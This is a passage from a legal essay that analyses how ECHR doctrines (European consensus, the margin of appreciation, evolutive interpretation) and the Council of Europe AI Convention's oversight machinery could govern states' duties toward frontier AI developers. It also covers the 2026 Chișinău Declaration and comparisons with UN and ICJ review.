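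### Twenty-seven out of forty-six

Setting aside which states host developers, Europe has a large body of AI law to count. The EU's AI Act binds 27 of the 46 states party to the ECHR. Even if none of the other 19 has a comparable law, a British patient complaining that Britain puts no binding duty on a London developer could point out that 59% of ECHR states have binding rules for general-purpose models sold on their markets. That is a majority, though slightly below the lowest figure in *A, B and C*, which was about 30 states out of 47, or 64%. If Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which usually adopt the EU's single-market laws, also applied the Act, the figure would rise to 30 out of 46, or 65%.

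All 27 EU states count because of a single decision, the adoption of the AI Act. In *Marper*, the fifteen states with stricter rules had each made their own law, so undoing the consensus would have taken many parliaments. Here it would take one EU amendment. If the EU postponed the duties on general-purpose models, as it has already postponed other parts of the Act, the count would drop from 27 to zero on the same day. Britain's margin of appreciation might then widen even though neither its own law nor the danger had changed.

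Whether the 27 EU states bound by the AI Act should count as 27 depends on why consensus matters. If it matters as evidence that many societies separately reached the same conclusion, the Act is much weaker evidence than 27 national laws would be, and counting the EU as one lawmaker beside the other 19 states gives one out of 20, or 5%. If it matters because states have accepted an obligation, all 27 count, since the Act binds every one of them, including any that voted against it. The second view is more convincing for a court whose authority comes from a treaty between states, but it means that a change to one law could remove all 27 states from the count.

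The figures below rest on the same assumption about the 19 other states. The AI Convention figures use signatures and ratifications as of late October 2026.

| What the judges might count | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| States with binding rules for general-purpose models on the market | 27 of 46 | 59% |
| Separate lawmakers with such rules, the EU counting as one | 1 of 20 | 5% |
| States that have signed the AI Convention themselves or belong to the EU, which has signed | 42 of 46 | 91% |
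| States that have ratified the AI Convention in their own name | 0 of 46 | 0% |
| States that clearly regulate a model used only inside the company that built it | 0 of 46 | 0% |

The patient and the government could both count accurately and reach opposite conclusions, because the patient would ask about models on the market and the government about internal use. If the harm came from a model the company had not yet released, the government's question would be the better one, since the AI Act may not cover such a model.

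### Which states and promises should count

A state with no frontier developer gives up little by passing strict rules for one. A state that hosts a developer could fairly say that Malta or Moldova has not had to weigh the loss of jobs and tax revenue. This is a good reason to give such states' laws less weight on how a government should regulate training, but not to ignore them, because these countries would also suffer if a stolen or badly controlled model attacked their hospitals. On rules for selling and using models, every state should count, because each has customers to protect.

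Counting other states also partly corrects a defect in the margin, which lets a host state overlook people abroad. If the judges count Portuguese law, the Portuguese parliament's view of the risk has some effect on the margin Britain gets. This gives a Portuguese patient only indirect influence, because the complaint must still come from someone within Britain's jurisdiction, but it is more than she would otherwise have.

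An unratified signature is weaker evidence than a law in force, but the Court has not always insisted on ratification. In *Marckx v Belgium* (1979), about children born outside marriage, it relied on two treaties with only four ratifications each, though both were in force, unlike the AI Convention. The 91% figure could also overstate agreement, because a signature shows that a state accepts that it should address the risks from private companies, but not that it accepts binding duties for those companies, as Ukraine's open-ended declaration illustrates.

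Voluntary commitments by companies should not count towards consensus, because consensus measures what states have accepted, and a company can abandon its promise without any state changing its position. If several governments relied on such promises, a survey could show at most that they had chosen not to legislate. The commitments are still useful evidence on other points. If every leading developer tests its models for hacking ability before release, a government can hardly argue that requiring such tests would be impracticable, or that it did not know of the danger.

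### Objections and replies

Critics have long objected that consensus makes rights depend on majorities. Benvenisti argues against consensus much as he does against the margin, saying that because human rights exist partly to protect people against majorities, it is strange to define them by counting governments that majorities elected. *A, B and C* is difficult for both sides of this argument, because the consensus favoured the women but the judges set it aside out of respect for the majority in Ireland. In *Marper*, too, counting states helped people with little political support, since few politicians campaign for the privacy of former suspects. The objection is strongest where states agree on doing too little to protect rights.

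A related objection is that relying on consensus turns the ECHR's intended minimum standards into a maximum. States may always protect people better than the ECHR requires, but if the Court requires something new only after most states have adopted it, no government has to do more than most others already do. The delay may be tolerable for social questions that change slowly, but a frontier model can go from training to widespread use in less than a year. A survey of national laws would then show how states had responded to older and weaker systems.

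The method also depends heavily on who frames the survey, as the figures for *Marper* and for the AI Act show. People count differently even when they look at the same laws. In *A, B and C*, two campaign groups told the Court that 40 states allowed abortion on request or for broad social and economic reasons. The Court's closest comparable figures were 30 for abortion on request and 35 for reasons of well-being.

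The legal scholar Dzehtsiarou gives the fullest defence of the method in *European Consensus and the Legitimacy of the European Court of Human Rights*. The drafters of the ECHR agreed to its words in 1950, but their consent cannot by itself justify everything judges have since read into those words. Dzehtsiarou argues that the meaning of some terms can be tied to how the member states commonly use them. A ruling then rests on what the states have done instead of on the judges' opinions. The book draws on more than 30 interviews with judges of the Court, so it is also good evidence of how they understand what they are doing.

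This defence has practical value for a court that depends on governments to carry out its judgments. Vogiatzis describes the heavy criticism of the Court for supposed activism, and Protocol 15, which refers to the margin, partly reflects that criticism. Judges can answer it better by showing that most of Europe already does what they are asking than by citing only their own reading of Article 8. Licht reports a view among scholars that such arguments make national judges and lawyers more likely to follow a ruling. The method can also make rulings more predictable. When Parliament changed the law on DNA in 2001, it could have looked abroad, or at Scotland, and seen how exceptional the new power would be.

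Dzehtsiarou sets two conditions for relying on European consensus, that it rest on real evidence and that the Court apply it consistently. *A, B and C* is hard to reconcile with consistent application, since a stronger majority than the AI Act could supply did not narrow Ireland's margin. For frontier systems, the evidence is the greater difficulty. A careful survey could show a good deal about models on the market but almost nothing about training and internal use. To protect people at those stages, a court would have to rely on the seriousness of the danger and the pioneer's special responsibility, and admit that it was not following a European consensus.

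## Interpretation that changes over time, and pressure to reverse it

European states have not agreed on what a company may do with an unreleased model, but the Strasbourg Court does not always wait for agreement before reinterpreting the ECHR. Through evolutive interpretation, it gives the treaty's words the meaning they have under present conditions, even if the drafters had something narrower in mind. The Court has done this since the 1970s, and some governments have now asked it to use the same method in their favour.

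### From birching to collective bargaining

In 1972 a juvenile court on the Isle of Man sentenced Anthony Tyrer, aged 15, to three strokes of the birch for assaulting a senior pupil at his school. Two policemen held him over a table while a third beat him. Article 3 of the ECHR prohibits "degrading" punishment, but the people who drafted it in 1950 may well not have thought it covered birching, which English courts could order until 1948. The island's Attorney General argued that the punishment was not degrading because it did not outrage local opinion.

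In *Tyrer v United Kingdom* (1978), the Court found a breach by six votes to one. It called the ECHR a "living instrument" and took account of the standards for punishing offenders that member states commonly accepted at the time. Stone Sweet, Sandholtz and Andenas cite it in *The Failure to Destroy the Authority of the European Court* as the case in which the judges refused to let a state's "original intent" control the treaty's meaning.

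In *Christine Goodwin v United Kingdom* (2002), the Court went further and departed from its own recent judgments. Goodwin was a transgender woman who had undergone surgery through the National Health Service, but British law still treated her as a man. She could not draw her pension at 60 like other women, and she could not marry a man. The Court had rejected similar claims in 1986, 1990 and 1998, the last by 11 votes to 9. Four years later, all 17 judges ruled for Goodwin.

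European law had changed little in the meantime. The campaign group Liberty told the Court that no more European states had granted full legal recognition since 1998, although countries elsewhere had. The judges gave more weight to a "continuing international trend" than to the lack of a common European approach. By the same reasoning, a court hearing a case about frontier developers could consider a trend that began outside Europe, for instance in California, where it has no jurisdiction.

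Rulings of this kind can also change the law in states that were not parties to the case. Helfer and Voeten (2022), in *Walking Back Human Rights in Europe*, cite their earlier finding that a Strasbourg judgment on the rights of gay and transgender people led an average of five additional countries to change their policies within five years, and eight within ten.

The most useful precedent for AI is *Demir and Baykara v Turkey* (2008), about a union of municipal civil servants. In 1993 the union signed a collective agreement with the city council of Gaziantep. The Turkish Court of Cassation later held that the union had no legal power to sign it, and the union's members had to repay the extra money they had received. Article 11 of the ECHR protects the right to form trade unions but does not mention collective bargaining, and in the 1970s the European Court of Human Rights had declined to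 read a right to bargain collectively into it.

In 2008 they unanimously did so, relying partly on the European Social Charter, a separate Council of Europe treaty. Turkey had ratified the Charter without its two articles on organising and bargaining, and it objected that the Court was binding it to rules it had refused. The judges replied that a state need not have ratified every relevant treaty, as long as the treaties show a "continuous evolution" in international law or in the laws of most member states. The ruling imposed less on Turkey than it appears to, because Turkey had accepted a collective bargaining treaty of the International Labour Organization in 1952, but the Court's principle does not require such acceptance.

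### How the AI Convention could change the ECHR

Suppose a British patient complains that the government failed to regulate a London AI developer. The judges could look to other international law to decide what the state's duty to protect the patient requires.

The general rule, Article 31(3)(c) of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, requires an interpreter to take account of relevant rules of international law "applicable in the relations between the parties". On a strict reading, the AI Convention would not qualify, even once in force, unless it bound all 46 ECHR states. The Court's approach in *Demir and Baykara* avoids this obstacle because it treated other treaties as evidence of how the law was developing and did not need them to bind Turkey. In the Istanbul rubbish tip case, the Court had already cited a 1993 treaty on liability for dangerous activities that had not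 entered into force.

The AI Convention could then fill a gap in the case law on dangerous activities, which requires states to supervise those activities but does not expressly require the supervisor to be independent. Article 26 of the AI Convention requires an independent oversight body with adequate powers and expertise, and Article 16 requires repeated risk assessment throughout a system's life. If the judges treated these provisions as the current standard for protecting people from AI, every ECHR state would have to meet that standard, including Serbia and Türkiye, which have not signed the AI Convention.

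This would be a real gain, but the AI Convention offers less to borrow than the Social Charter did. The Charter contained a definite right to bargain collectively, and an expert committee had spent decades working out what it meant. Article 4 of the AI Convention only refers Parties back to their existing human rights obligations, so it would not help a court decide what those obligations require. A government could also cite the research exemption in Article 3(3) as evidence that states did not mean to regulate unreleased models. The patient's lawyers could answer with Article 21, which forbids any reading of the AI Convention that limits rights under other treaties. That would stop the government from using the exemption to reduce its duties under the ECHR, but it would not show that those duties cover training or internal use.

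### How its Parties could change the AI Convention

The AI Convention's own meaning could also change without amendment after it enters into force. Under Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention, an interpreter must take account of any later agreement between the parties about what their treaty means. Article 31(3)(b) adds any later practice that establishes such an agreement.

The phrase "made available for use" in the research exemption is an obvious candidate for reinterpretation. The Parties could agree at their conference that a company makes a model available when it lets its own employees use it for ordinary work. The exemption would then end when that use begins rather than at public release, and no parliament would have to ratify the change. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, concluded in 2018 that a decision adopted by consensus at such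 a conference can count as an agreement on interpretation if it expresses agreement in substance, and that the agreement need not be legally binding.

The main limit on agreements about interpretation is that every Party must support them. In the 2014 *Whaling in the Antarctic* case, Australia relied on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission to support its reading of the whaling treaty. The International Court of Justice declined to treat the resolutions as agreements on interpretation because Japan, among others, had not supported them. A state that hosts a frontier developer and has joined the AI Convention could therefore block a stricter reading by withholding its support. Agreement would be easiest among the first few Parties, since there may be no host state among them, but an early strict reading might give host states another reason not to join.

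The same rule could also weaken the treaty. If Parties relied on voluntary codes for years and nobody objected, a government could argue that this practice had settled what "appropriate measures" means. The Commission concluded that silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. Parties that want to keep the stricter reading available therefore have reason to object on the record.

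### Did states agree to this?

Critics of evolutive interpretation argue that a state is bound only by what it accepted, and that no state in 1950 accepted a ban on birching or a duty to recognise a change of gender. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, the British judge who dissented in *Tyrer*, had already argued in *Golder* (1975) that a treaty reaching so far into domestic affairs demanded a "cautious and conservative interpretation". On this view, judges who extend a treaty make law without answering to voters and bind parliaments that cannot easily reverse them.

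The usual reply is that states chose general words for a treaty with no end date. The International Court of Justice endorsed this reasoning in 2009, in a dispute over an 1858 treaty that let Costa Rica use the San Juan river for commerce. Nicaragua argued that commerce meant only trade in goods. The court held that it included carrying tourists, because parties who use generic terms in a lasting treaty must generally be presumed to have intended "an evolving meaning". This reasoning applies at least as well to the ECHR, whose preamble refers to the "further realisation" of human rights.

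It is also hard to say whose original intention should count. According to Stone Sweet and colleagues, the founders were split between the British government and its allies, who wanted an "insurance policy against dictatorship", and many members of the parliamentary assembly, who hoped for something closer to a European constitution. States had chances to object later. In 1998, two decades after *Tyrer*, Protocol 11 gave individuals an unrestricted right to take a state to the Court, and by the mid-2000s every member state had made the ECHR enforceable in its own courts.

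I find the reply persuasive for words such as "degrading".

Interpretation that changes over time works less well for the AI Convention than for the ECHR. The ECHR's drafters did not consider AI in 1950, so a court that applies the ECHR to a frontier developer contradicts no choice they made. But the AI Convention's negotiators removed binding duties on AI providers that had been in the Zero Draft. A judge who read those duties back into "appropriate measures" would be overriding a recorded decision. A new agreement among the Parties would not raise that problem, because the states would be changing their own decision.

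### Years to judgment and months between models

Even a court willing to update the law does so slowly. The dates below run from the first application in Strasbourg to the final judgment.

| Case | Application | Final judgment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tyrer* (birching) | September 1972 | April 1978 | 5 years 7 months |
| *Goodwin* (legal gender) | June 1995 | July 2002 | 7 years 1 month |
| *Demir and Baykara* (collective bargaining) | October 1996 | November 2008 | 12 years 1 month |
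| *Big Brother Watch* (bulk interception) | September 2013 | May 2021 | 7 years 8 months |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen* (climate) | November 2020 | April 2024 | 3 years 4 months |

The Court decided *KlimaSeniorinnen* quickly by these standards because it gave the case priority. But the Swiss women had first applied to the national authorities in November 2016, more than seven years before they won.

Frontier developers work to a much shorter cycle. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months apart, which is less time than *KlimaSeniorinnen* took in Strasbourg alone. Smaller upgrades come more often. Anthropic released new versions of Claude Opus in May, August and November 2025. At that rate, a case as long as *KlimaSeniorinnen* would span about 13 releases, and one as long as *Big Brother Watch* about 30. OpenAI did not exist when campaigners brought *Big Brother Watch*,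 and it had released GPT-3 by the time they won.

The delay matters most for a complaint about a particular model, because the company would probably have withdrawn the model before the judgment. It matters less if the complaint is about a missing system of regulation, since a ruling that a state must have an independent supervisor applies to later models too. Until the judgment, though, the Strasbourg court would give people no protection.

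The Court can act within days by ordering an interim measure, which requires a state to hold off while a case is pending. The European Court of Human Rights' *Responding to realities of instrumentalisation of migration at Belarus border* (2026) describes a man whom Poland sent to Belarus in October 2021 while such a measure was in force. The Court did not find a violation on that ground until November 2026. Interim measures are also meant for people facing an imminent risk of irreparable harm, and hardly anyone could show such a risk from a model they had never heard of.

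### Do the judges retreat under pressure?

Judges who can expand rights as conditions change can also contract them, and governments have pressed them to do so since about 2010. The Court has never openly overruled one of its own judgments to a government's benefit, so a retreat is hard to detect. Helfer and Voeten therefore examined the nearly 400 Grand Chamber judgments from 1999 to 2018 and counted those with a "walking back dissent", a separate opinion by minority judges asserting that the majority had overturned earlier case law, openly or tacitly, in the government's favour.

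The share of Grand Chamber judgments with at least one such opinion rose from 24% between 1999 and 2005 to 40% (56 judgments) between 2012 and 2018. The increase remained after Helfer and Voeten controlled for signs that the cases had become harder or more contested. They call this "suggestive evidence" that the Court is cutting back rights without admitting it, but acknowledge that dissenters may exaggerate to sharpen their criticism or to invite new cases.

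Stone Sweet and two colleagues tested whether the dissenters were right. They chose 23 judgments from 2012 to 2017 that they thought most likely to support the theory, because the Court had invoked evolutive interpretation, the margin of appreciation or European consensus. Each of the three read every judgment separately. They found a retreat in only one, *S.A.S. v France* (2014), which upheld the French ban on full-face veils, and one of the three disagreed about that judgment. They also disputed some of the original coding. In *Biao v Denmark* (2016), for example, they found no judge who had accused the majority of overturning precedent.

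Helfer and Voeten defended their study in a 2021 rejoinder. Their original article had already distinguished what minority judges assert from whether the majority really changed the law. Both findings can therefore be true: minority judges increasingly think that the Court is retreating, and outside readers of the leading cases mostly disagree. The 23 judgments are a better test of actual retreat, but the sample is small, and the three scholars who read them had set out to check a thesis they doubted.

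Neither count captures refusals to expand rights, the outcome that matters most for frontier AI. Stone Sweet and colleagues note that the Court declined to expand rights in some of the 23 cases, but they did not count this as a retreat, which is reasonable for their purpose. However, the Court has no established protection from frontier systems to cut back, so judges who had become more cautious would leave the existing case law unchanged.

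### The Chișinău Declaration

The latest pressure concerns migration. In May 2025 nine heads of state or government, led by those of Italy and Denmark, published a letter in which they argued that the Court had extended the ECHR beyond its original intentions. The Council of Europe then took over the discussion (Gauci 2026, *The Chisinau Declaration on the ECHR and Migration*), and on 15 May 2026 all 46 member states adopted the Chișinău Declaration by consensus.

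EIN's *New Council of Europe declaration clarifies ECHR interpretation* reproduces the declaration's text. The states declared that the ECHR system is "subsidiary to the safeguarding of human rights at national level", and that national authorities are in principle better placed than an international court to judge local needs. They said that these authorities have a margin of appreciation subject to the Court's supervision, and they welcomed the "continuing further development" of both subsidiarity and the margin of appreciation. They also said that the Court should have strong reasons before substituting its own view for that of national courts that have balanced the interests according to its criteria. They noted that the margin is wide on national security.

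The states also twice called the ECHR a living instrument. Thym (2026), in *The Chișinău Declaration*, reads this as "reversed dynamism". For decades the Court used present-day conditions mainly to expand migrants' rights. Governments now describe hostile states' use of migrants as a new phenomenon and want the same method used to limit those rights. The Solicitors Journal's *The Chișinău Political Declaration* likewise describes the wording as unusual, because lawyers normally invoke the living instrument to support a broader reading.

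The opposing reading is that the states only restated existing law, and Thym acknowledges its merits. Government experts compiled the migration passages from statements in the Court's own judgments, and the Declaration does not reject any earlier ruling. The general passages also support this reading, because the sentences about a range of legitimate solutions and about the Court not substituting its own assessment are almost the same as in the Copenhagen Declaration of 2018. However, the Chișinău Declaration does not repeat Copenhagen's assurance that strengthening subsidiarity was not meant to weaken human rights protection.

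The migration passages are a clearer departure. Gauci points out that earlier declarations dealt mainly with institutions and procedure, while this one addresses the meaning of particular rights. Independent UN experts warned in a June statement published by the UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders (2026) that a potentially excessive margin would undermine the Court's supervision.

Needleman (2026), in *The Chișinău Declaration*, notes that the Declaration is not legally binding and does not amend the ECHR. It may still have legal effect, because an agreement on interpretation under Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention need not be binding, and every party to the ECHR took part in the Declaration. A government could therefore argue that the judges must take it into account. The Court could answer that the same text recognises the Court as the authoritative interpreter and offers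 few definite interpretations to follow.

### The November judgments

Thym had suggested that the first test would be three cases about people whom Belarus had helped to cross into Poland, Latvia and Lithuania. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided them on 24 November 2026. Earlier case law required states to check whether a third country had an adequate asylum procedure before sending an asylum seeker there without examining the claim. The Court held that this check was irrelevant when the third country was itself exploiting the migrants. States must instead identify people who are evidently vulnerable, such as children, or who have a specific basis for claiming an immediate risk of serious harm.

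The Court found violations for the man protected by the interim measure, and for the children in the Latvian case and the relatives with them. By 11 votes to 6, it found none for a group of Cubans in the Lithuanian case, although Lithuania had since recognised them as refugees. Heri (2026) writes in *On Instrumentalizing Migration* that the judges clearly meant to accommodate states' concerns, though they defined the hostile use of migration somewhat more narrowly than the governments had. Amnesty International called the judgments a devastating blow to the absolute prohibition of torture in *Europe* (2026).

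The judges treated the situation as new and gave states a lighter duty in it, without overruling any earlier judgment. This is how Helfer and Voeten expected a retreat to look. It is impossible to tell from the judgments alone whether the Declaration caused the change, because the Court had already ruled for Spain in a border case in 2020.

A government could make the same argument about AI, claiming that competition with hostile powers is a new reality that justifies lighter duties. The comparison is weak because the Court's reasoning depended on a foreign state deliberately exploiting the ECHR's protections, which a domestic developer does not do. But complaints about AI would often rest on the right to private life, which allows states to balance interests, and Thym thinks subsidiarity and the margin have the most room there.

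The Polish case's ruling on jurisdiction may matter more. Zaruchas (2026) reports in *A Passive Trap* that the Court, with four judges dissenting, limited how far a state's jurisdiction extends beyond its border, because the border guards who stopped the applicants from crossing had been merely passive. If physically keeping people out can be too passive to bring them within a state's jurisdiction, failing to regulate a company is unlikely to bring a patient abroad within it.

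The Chișinău Declaration does not mention AI, but its general passages would still apply to a case about a frontier developer. A government could cite the margin of appreciation, while a complainant could point out that the states want the ECHR to remain applicable "in response to novel challenges".

The EU ratified the AI Convention at the same ministerial session where 46 states adopted the Declaration. The EU was not one of those states, and the two acts have little legal connection. The timing shows that European governments see no conflict between supporting a treaty on AI and asking the Court for more deference. It does not show that they want deference on AI or stricter oversight of it. Ratification commits the EU to little beyond its own AI Act.

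Governments took twelve months to get from the letter of the nine to a text that all 46 accepted, but none of those 46 ratified the AI Convention in the twenty months between its opening for signature and the Chișinău session. An agreed interpretation of the AI Convention need not take long either, if its future Parties wanted one as much.

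## Who checks states under the AI Convention

Future Parties would have to agree on such an interpretation in the Conference of the Parties, a body of government representatives set up under Article 23. Most outside examination of how a state carries out the AI Convention will also take place there. A margin of appreciation presupposes a court that decides where it ends, and the AI Convention has no such court. States must instead report to the Conference, appoint their own oversight bodies, and negotiate with any Party that objects.

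### The Conference and its rules

Any Party can raise a problem with how the treaty is working, including the effects of another Party's declaration on private companies. The governments discuss it in the Conference of the Parties and may adopt a recommendation. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), recommendations are not legally binding, but Parties should take them into account in good faith. People harmed by an AI system have no right to bring a complaint to the Conference, although it may hold public hearings.

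The only sanction is that the Conference may restrict the participation of a Party that the Council of Europe has expelled for a serious breach of its founding principles, as it expelled Russia in 2022. A similar rule applies to Parties outside Europe. A democracy that upheld those principles but did nothing about frontier AI systems would not face this sanction.

The treaty sets no timetable for meetings. The Council's Secretary General must call one when it is needed, or when the Committee of Ministers or more than half of the Parties request it. The drafters' commentary suggests that only such a request can trigger a meeting. The treaty's wording should prevail, since the commentary states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* (Amoroso, 2025) concludes that the commentary is at most a supplementary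 aid where the treaty's text is unclear.

Most of the Conference's important features are still undecided. Within a year of the treaty's entry into force, the Parties must adopt rules of procedure by consensus, meaning no Party maintains an objection. The rules will settle how the Conference votes and what reports must contain, and could also settle whether the Conference publishes those reports and whether outsiders may comment. A single Party can therefore hold up the rules, and the treaty provides no solution if the year passes without agreement.

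In April 2026, a dispute over one organisation's observer status illustrated the problem on a small scale in the committee that acts as the treaty's custodian. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), Türkiye objected to admitting the International Network Against Cyber Hate as an observer, and the committee unanimously accepted the objection. The next day, the committee reopened the question at the request of the Netherlands, could not agree unanimously on whether to refer it to the Committee of Ministers, and postponed it until June.

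### Twenty-seven votes for the European Union

The hardest question about the rules may be how many votes the EU gets. *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), in which the Council of the European Union approved ratification, sets the aim of obtaining 27 votes, one for each member state. The European Commission would cast them after coordinating with those states. If the other Parties refuse, the Commission should, under the decision, propose letting the member states join the treaty alongside the EU.

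The figures below assume that every other Party has one vote.

| Who has ratified | Votes of other Parties | EU share with 27 votes | EU share with one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU and four states, the minimum for entry into force | 4 | 87% | 20% |
| All 21 current signatories | 20 | 57% | 5% |
| The EU, every non-EU member of the Council of Europe and the five non-European signatories | 24 | 53% | 4% |

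With 27 votes, the EU could pass any decision that needs a simple majority, even with the largest membership now foreseeable. Its request for those votes is reasonable in one respect, because otherwise a Union of 27 countries would have the same vote as San Marino. But the EU could also defeat any recommendation about its own conduct, and its recommendations to others would carry little political weight if hardly anyone else had voted for them. The rules need consensus, so Britain, Norway or any other early Party can refuse the EU 27 votes, and the EU can refuse rules that deny it those votes. The Parties might avoid the argument by taking every decision by consensus, but each government could then veto criticism of itself.

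The same decision also bars the Commission from taking a position in the Conference on AI activities that protect national security, because security remains the responsibility of each member state. If a host state classified all testing of a model's hacking abilities as a security matter, the EU, the largest bloc in the Conference, would take no position on it.

### Reports that states write about themselves

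Each Party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about AI in the public sector and in private companies. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician who examined the draft for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, thought this duty made up for letting states choose how to deal with companies (*Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). She would have preferred to give the Conference an explicit power to review implementation, but thought its powers to identify problems and make recommendations gave it enough of a legal basis to do so. She expected peer pressure to improve how states deal with companies over time.

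Her reading is plausible, but a government that disliked being reviewed could point out that the negotiators left the word "review" out of Article 23. The reports are also limited as evidence because each government writes its own. The treaty does not oblige the Conference to visit a country or collect evidence from anyone else. If a Party reported that its developers had signed a code of practice, the other governments would have no independent way to learn whether the developers followed it.

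The first Parties' reports will also not be due until April 2029, even if the treaty enters into force on 1 April 2027, the earliest possible date.

Article 25 may be more useful for frontier systems, although it is a duty to cooperate, under which no one is judged. Parties must "as appropriate" share information about significant risks, including those that have arisen in research and in the private sector. The treaty's exemption for research and development expressly preserves this duty. So a host state that learned of a dangerous ability in an unreleased model should consider telling the other Parties, even if the rest of the treaty did not yet apply to the model. But "as appropriate" leaves the decision to the host state, which can share only what the developer has told it or what its own inspectors have found.

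### Oversight bodies at home

Only the national bodies under Article 26 could oversee a developer directly. Each Party must make one or more bodies responsible for overseeing compliance with the treaty, and ensure that they are independent and impartial and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. Such a body might receive complaints and company records, and it could issue orders or fines if national law allowed, but it could not make up for a law the state had not passed.

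The independence the Convention requires is weaker than it sounds. The drafters meant "functional" independence from the officials and politicians involved, and they accepted that an oversight function could sit inside a government body that supervises AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, employs specialists who test frontier models, but it belongs to the department that also promotes the AI industry, and it cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Britain could argue that the institute qualified once it had some guarantees against interference. A new commission outside government might be more independent but know far less about AI.

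Ævarsdóttir proposed listing the powers that every such body should have, including powers to investigate and to act on complaints. The final text requires only "necessary" powers and leaves each Party to decide what those are. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, whose members are likely candidates for this oversight role, complained at the end of the negotiations that the draft lacked "sufficiently robust and independent oversight mechanisms" both in Strasbourg and at the national level.

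If a government appoints a weak oversight body, the Conference could recommend a stronger one. The country's citizens could do little through the treaty, because the complaints it entitles them to make go to an authority in their own state.

### Disputes between Parties

Article 29 covers disagreements between Parties about what the treaty means or whether one of them has complied. The Parties must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. If they all agree, they may take the dispute to the Conference, which then has a purely consultative role. The treaty names no court or arbitrator and sets no deadline.

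If Portugal had joined and believed that Britain was failing to oversee a dangerous developer in London, it could ask for talks, and Britain would have to take part in good faith. If the talks failed, Britain could decline arbitration and carry on as before. Portugal might also hesitate to ask. Governments seldom accuse each other of human rights failures, partly because they need each other's cooperation on other matters. The UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has had a procedure for complaints between states since 1979, but no state used it for more than four decades.

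### The same treaty with and without a court

These arrangements matter less for a member of the Council of Europe, because people can still bring cases against it in the Strasbourg Court. The Treaty Database lists five non-European signatories (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), and the Court has no jurisdiction over them. They differ a good deal in which other international bodies can review them.

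| State | Regional human rights court | Individual complaints to the UN Human Rights Committee | General acceptance of the International Court of Justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, in Strasbourg | No | Yes, with conditions |
| Uruguay | Yes, the Inter-American Court | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | No | Yes | Yes, with conditions |
| Japan | No | No | Yes, with conditions |
| Israel | No | No | No |
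| United States | No | No | No |

The United States, which hosts most of the leading developers, is at the bottom of this table. If it ratified, the Conference would be nearly the only international body in which anyone could question its record under the treaty. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights can receive complaints against the United States and Canada but can only make recommendations. American courts may protect people well against AI companies, but the treaty would not require them to.

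The EU is also an awkward case, because it has not joined the ECHR and only states can be parties before the International Court of Justice.

Britain would take on more risk than the United States by ratifying the AI Convention, because the Strasbourg Court could use it to interpret Britain's duties under the ECHR. This might make Britain cautious about ratifying, though it could already face such cases without doing so.

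### The UN Human Rights Committee

Two UN bodies have reviewed national discretion without granting the kind of margin the Strasbourg Court does. The Human Rights Committee, whose 18 independent experts monitor the Covenant, had earlier accepted something similar in *Hertzberg v Finland* (1982), when it allowed the Finnish authorities "a certain margin of discretion" on public morals. The complaint was about the censorship of radio and television programmes on homosexuality.

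The Committee later changed course. General Comment 34 (2011), on freedom of expression, rejected the "margin of appreciation" as the measure of that freedom. The Committee decides for itself whether a restriction was necessary, and the government must show specifically what threat led to it. Applied to AI, this approach would require a government to explain why voluntary testing was enough to deal with a particular danger, rather than simply claim to be better placed to judge.

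But a reviewer that rejects the doctrine is not always strict. General Comment 34 cites *Länsman v Finland* (1994), in which Sami reindeer herders objected to a company's quarrying on a mountain in their grazing area. The Committee refused to measure Finland's freedom to encourage business by a margin of appreciation, but it found no violation because the quarrying had been limited and the authorities had consulted the herders. The Strasbourg Court might well have reached the same result by granting a margin.

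The Committee also examines what states do about private companies. In *Portillo Cáceres v Paraguay* (2019), it found that Paraguay had violated the right to life by failing to enforce its pesticide rules on large soya farms, after a farmer living nearby died. Someone in Canada or Uruguay could cite that decision in a complaint about an AI developer.

But the Committee's decisions are not formally binding, and governments sometimes reject them. In 2018 it held that Canada had violated the rights of Nell Toussaint, an undocumented migrant who had been refused publicly funded health care while seriously ill. Canada replied that it disagreed and would take no further measures. The Committee gives states less latitude than the Strasbourg court does in interpreting their obligations, but states can more easily ignore its decisions.

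### The International Court of Justice on climate targets

Like the AI Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate change lets each state decide much of what its duty requires. Every party sets its own target for cutting emissions, known as a nationally determined contribution. Some governments argued that they could therefore decide how ambitious their targets should be.

In its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice unanimously held that this discretion is limited. A target must reflect the state's highest possible ambition, and the targets together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. States must also do their best to achieve their targets, and the Court described the standard of care as stringent. A state can be responsible for failing to regulate emissions by private companies.

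A host state could not easily dismiss this reasoning by saying it had never joined a treaty on AI. The Court also relied on the duty under general international law to prevent significant harm to the environment, which binds states whether or not they have joined the climate treaties. A court would have to decide whether a comparable duty covers damage that an AI model causes in another country. The *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949 offers some support for such a duty, since it held that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

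The opinion would be harder to apply to the AI Convention, because the Paris Agreement contains a numerical temperature goal and the AI Convention has no equivalent. The Paris Agreement sets a limit of 2°C and calls for efforts to stay within 1.5°C. The Court treated 1.5°C as the primary goal because the parties had said so in later conference decisions. Under the AI Convention, a judge would have little basis for faulting a lenient government, beyond the requirement that measures be proportionate to the risk. The Conference could improve on this by agreeing what adequate oversight of a frontier developer involves. Even a non-binding text might later give a court a standard to apply.

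The UN General Assembly asked for the opinion in March 2023, after a campaign that Pacific law students had started in 2019, so nobody had to sue a government. The Assembly could ask about AI in the same way, without the consent of any host state, although the answer would again be advisory.

### Experts on violence against women

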